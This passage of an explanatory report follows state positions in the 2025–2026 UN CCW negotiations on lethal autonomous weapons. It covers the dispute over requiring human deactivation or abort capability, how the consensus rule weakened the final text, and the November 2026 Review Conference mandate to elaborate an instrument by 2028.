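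Türkiye also sought flexibility over changes that a weapon makes to its own mission. It proposed that a human could authorize later use of the modified system, so that the weapon would not need permission for each change while out of contact. Germany considered human authorization necessary for any substantial change. The difference could determine whether a weapon searching for armour may extend its search to another road during the jamming. An operator who restored contact afterwards could prevent only further attacks.

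### Control of the weapon or of its effects

The ICRC supported the deactivation measure but did not claim that the law requires direct control over every weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the Group that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. Users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Bulgaria took a similar view, and France said a commander can exercise control directly or indirectly, depending on the case.

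A mortar crew has no control over a shell in flight, but controls its effects by choosing the target, the ammunition and when to fire. The equivalent choices for an autonomous weapon are its mission parameters.

The ICRC's paper also proposed limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, then return to civilian use before a weapon strikes it. A tank is much less likely to change status, so the restriction would reduce one of the dangers of being unable to recall a weapon.

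If refugees walk up beside an enemy tank after an autonomous weapon is activated, the tank is still a military objective, but attacking it may now cause excessive civilian harm. The weapon's users may have anticipated its effects correctly when they activated it and still need to stop it ten minutes later.

Norway argued that attackers must reassess as circumstances change, so an assessment made before activation will sometimes be enough, but not always. It based this argument on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, which requires constant care to spare civilians. The same article requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

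Opponents of a fixed duty can reply that the legal standard for commanders is what they could reasonably expect. Singapore emphasized that this standard is prospective and does not require perfect prediction, and the United Kingdom pointed out that Article 57 itself refers to expected effects. No one can suspend a shell that is already in the air. On this view, the duty to cancel applies only while cancellation is possible, and does not require a state to extend that period.

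That reply works well for a shell that lands within a minute. It is less convincing for a weapon that searches for two hours, because a state could largely avoid the duty to cancel by choosing a design that nobody can contact. Norway's argument supports an abort link where the facts are likely to change during the operation and tighter limits cannot keep the risk to civilians low, but it doesn't show that every autonomous weapon needs one. It also relies on the wording of Additional Protocol I, which does not directly bind the United States or Israel because they are not parties to it.

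### Duties or options

Delegations that agreed on the value of deactivation still disagreed about whether the text should require it. Egypt complained that the list of measures didn't specify who had to carry them out and lacked a verb of obligation. It wanted a sentence with states as the subject and "shall" or "should ensure" as the verb, because states could otherwise treat the measures as aspirations. Bangladesh feared that expressions such as "can limit" and "include inter alia" would make essential safeguards optional. Panama was open to making the opening line compulsory.

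Australia could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances. France said that not all of them are always necessary, and Israel wanted to introduce them with "where appropriate". The Republic of Korea regarded the measures as illustrative and thought that "inter alia" supported its reading. But "inter alia" means only that the list is incomplete. An incomplete list can still bind states to everything on it, and Belgium asked for roughly this when it requested measures that were mandatory but not exhaustive.

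The United States considered three measures always necessary in an attack: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and limiting civilian harm. It did not include deactivation or intervention during operation, because they are sometimes infeasible.

The ICRC regarded all the measures as required, though their details would vary. It noted that they contained no numerical thresholds and reflected existing military practice. It also pointed out that the deactivation measure required only that humans be able to act. This does not fully answer the American objection, because a small munition may have no room for a data link.

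The strength of the feasibility objection depends on what a state would have to build. Making the December 2025 wording mandatory would require little change to the anti-tank round, which already destroys itself, but would not help a gunner who learned of refugees after firing. Requiring a human abort command would force the manufacturer to redesign the round, and would help the gunner only if the command arrived in time.

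## How the consensus rule shaped the outcome

Because the Group worked by consensus, even if most delegations had agreed to require an abort command, they could not have outvoted the rest. If 127 parties wanted a sentence requiring that humans be able to deactivate a weapon, and one preferred no report to a report with that sentence, the Chair would have to find weaker wording that the dissenter preferred to no report. The other 127 would then have to decide whether that wording was still worth having.

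Bargaining under the consensus rule favours governments that are content with existing law. They lose little if the talks fail, so others believe them when they threaten to block a text. If a government that wants new rules blocks a weak text, it ends up with no text at all.

### How one objection changes a text

According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained on 3 September 2026 why he had removed the paragraph against making or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. He said some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied treaty language, but "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He left the matter to possible future negotiations.

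A Chair can also keep a passage but weaken what it requires. Because in den Bosch decided that an understanding of a weapon is difficult to ensure, the same draft asked states to ensure only that the weapon *can* be understood.

"Without prejudice" clauses postpone the dispute over whether an instrument will be legally binding. The 2023 mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), asked for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". States that wanted a treaty could therefore draft alongside states that wanted a voluntary declaration or nothing at all. However, negotiators don't know whether the wording they are negotiating will ever bind anyone.

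Finally, a delegation can let the text pass and record its own interpretation. This does not change the text, and no other party has to agree with the interpretation.

Objections had already weakened the outcome of the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Many states wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but others, including Russia, India and the United States, opposed it. The conference gave the Group ten more days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures by consensus, without committing any state to a treaty.

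### The last session, 31 August to 5 September 2026

When in den Bosch circulated his revised draft on the Thursday morning, the Group had a day and a half left. Several delegations said they could accept it. Switzerland called it a "minimum substantive basis", Brazil said further dilution would be untenable, and Belgium said "the only way to build from here is up". Russia welcomed the draft but wanted more changes. The United States was satisfied with the overall approach but wanted to correct its account of the law. In den Bosch agreed that the law had to be right but cautioned against too much zeal ("pas trop de zèle").

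He kept paragraphs 34 to 37, which covered the human role and the measures supporting it, out of that afternoon's reading. Delegations regarded them as a package, and he sent them to informal talks that evening. Informal talks make it easier to trade concessions but harder for outsiders to tell which delegation asked for a change.

On Friday, in den Bosch himself made a statement for the record, according to the United Nations transcript. Delegations had asked what "specific group of targets" meant in the characterization of LAWS. He answered that it meant a grouping the attacking personnel had chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. The phrase does not exclude from the characterization a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, such as enemy armour. This could matter for deactivation, because a munition sent against one identified tank column might fall outside the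 text altogether, in which case any measure in the text for stopping a weapon would not apply to it.

He then proposed to "stop the clock" and asked delegations to return at 19:30. When diplomats stop the clock, they treat a meeting that runs past midnight as still taking place on its last scheduled day, in this case 4 September.

The text was still changing in those last hours. On Friday afternoon, Türkiye commented on the measure about mission parameters as if it were still in the draft. A week later, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Norway said that the requirement for a human to authorize material changes to those parameters had not made it into the final text. France also listed limits on such changes among the elements missing from the text.

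Türkiye's comment is therefore weak evidence that deactivation, the next measure in earlier drafts, survived. Neither Norway nor France said that deactivation had been lost, and Norway said that some basic measures for keeping human control remained. But the ICRC found that the report lacked specific operational guidance, and Panama regretted the absence of measures on applying human judgment and control in practice.

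Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening of the text to "certain states, including Russia and the United States", which insisted on changing widely supported provisions. It also reports that the text was narrowed from international law as a whole to IHL. The United States sought flexibility on issues including human judgment, according to *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026), a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat.

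Brazil regretted that the final version did not recognize the prohibition of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. That prohibition came closest to covering a weapon that nobody can stop.

Austria complained about both the timing and the content of last-minute changes by a few delegations. Three years of drafting had shown which provisions had wide support, but late on the last night an objector could force the others to drop a provision or lose the report, because there was no time to look for alternative wording.

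In den Bosch defended the compromise at the preparatory meeting. He said that it was no delegation's preferred outcome and that each had made difficult concessions. He called it a stage in a longer process and thought that the understanding that delegations had built over 30 days of formal meetings was valuable in itself. Germany recalled how many ways the process could have been derailed and considered the result excellent.

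Both sides made concessions. The United States, which had resisted the term "human control" in 2019, accepted a text that requires "control and human judgment" and later praised those paragraphs as critical advances. Russia, which sees no need for new restrictions, accepted a structure of prohibitions and regulations. But Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Panama all said that stricter provisions had been lost, and these were more specific than the provisions that remained.

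### What Türkiye put on record

Türkiye joined the consensus while conceding very little. On Friday afternoon, its delegate gave a statement she had planned to give at the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, she said the elements create no new legal obligations and leave open the nature of any future instrument. Türkiye considered the qualifiers in the report's recommendations essential to its agreement.

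She then said that Türkiye understood "must", wherever it appeared in the text, to reflect existing obligations, which apply to each state only so far as that state has accepted them. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not want anyone to treat its agreement to the text as proof that the Protocol's rules bind it through customary law, which arises from the general practice of states.

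Türkiye's delegate said that "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the measure on mission parameters allowed autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a human had authorized beforehand. If Norway and France are right about the final text, the Group removed that measure a few hours later, so Türkiye's statement guarded against a provision that was not adopted.

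If a delegation claimed in 2027 that "control and human judgment" already requires an abort link on any weapon that spends two hours searching, Türkiye could cite its statement and reply that it joined the consensus on the opposite understanding. Its broader remark, that the words add nothing to existing law, would exclude a new duty. Its remark about constant control would not settle the point, because an operator can have the means to call off an attack without directing the weapon all the time.

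Türkiye said that the Group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one. The same week, Brazil spoke for 47 states that wanted to use the outcome as a basis for negotiations. Both sides could accept the report because it did not specify whether it would serve as that basis.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group's mandate ended with its report, so the parties needed a new mandate. At the September preparatory meeting, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Switzerland opposed simply renewing the old one. The ICRC called it "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and said the only sensible next step was to create the instrument. India preferred further structured deliberation. The United States suggested a mandate of several years with more sessions and technical subgroups, because it thought questions such as how to review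 modified weapons needed more time.

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Automated Decision Research reports, 42 countries declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the treaty's 128. By the middle of the Review Conference, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If the share of CCW parties among them was the same as in the Human Rights Watch count, about 90 could take part in CCW decisions, more than two thirds of the parties. Such a majority has political weight, but it cannot decide the outcome because the CCW works by consensus.

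The proposed mandate weakened in stages. In October, a group of seven countries called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the issue, proposed a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the two years. Løvold (2026) reports both plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. He also notes that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October, in a forum where one objection could not block it.

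The conference opened on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words.

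In the end, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement kept Schialer's deadline but dropped a commitment to binding rules. The rules that emerge could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

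### What this means for a deactivation clause

The November decision creates no new duty for states to make their weapons stoppable. The parties would first have to agree on a deactivation clause in the new talks, where any of them can object to it, and then adopt the instrument containing it. If that instrument is a protocol, it will bind only the states that join it.

How firm the clause can be also depends on whether the instrument will be legally binding, which states have not decided. The United States might accept an unqualified sentence about calling off attacks in a voluntary declaration but insist on adding "to the extent feasible" in a treaty. Supporters of a duty would then have to choose between firm wording without legal force and a binding rule that lets each state judge what is feasible. In 2006, negotiators faced a similar choice over how long mines could stay active and did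 not reach consensus.

Anything the 2026 report contains on deactivation remains open to change. The Group recommended the report's elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so Ireland may again propose a human capacity to act throughout an operation, and another delegation may propose deleting any measure on deactivation.

### Keeping the major powers in the room

Support for keeping the talks in the CCW extends well beyond the states that oppose a treaty. At the preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia called the convention the best platform and other forums counterproductive. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks, because separate forums could deepen divisions. India and the Republic of Korea stressed that the major military powers take part in the CCW. Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly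 be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out.

The September debate offers some evidence for this view. The United States answered Ireland's concern with its own measure on cancelling an engagement. A forum of like-minded states would not have needed wording that the United States could accept. But that wording included "to the extent feasible", so US participation produced a description of the safeguard without a commitment to provide it.

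Critics think the drawbacks of the consensus rule are too great. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against autonomous weapons, called the November agreement "empty" and blamed the consensus principle. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he urged frustrated states to take the issue to an assembly "where their voices will be heard". Farge reports that some observers and former military officials also want states to be ready to consider another process.

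States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW, after its own talks had fallen short of what many of them wanted. Both treaties contain much firmer prohibitions than the CCW had produced, but Russia and the United States joined neither. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise require an abort command without an exception for feasibility. It would change what its members buy and field, and it might put pressure on other states, but if Russia and the United States stayed out, it would not oblige them to equip their weapons with the data link that an abort command needs.

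The possibility of negotiating elsewhere can also strengthen the majority inside the CCW. If about 100 states could credibly start their own negotiations, a government that blocked every text in Geneva would risk having no say in the resulting treaty. That threat is weaker while some states that want a treaty, such as South Africa, also want to keep the talks in the CCW.
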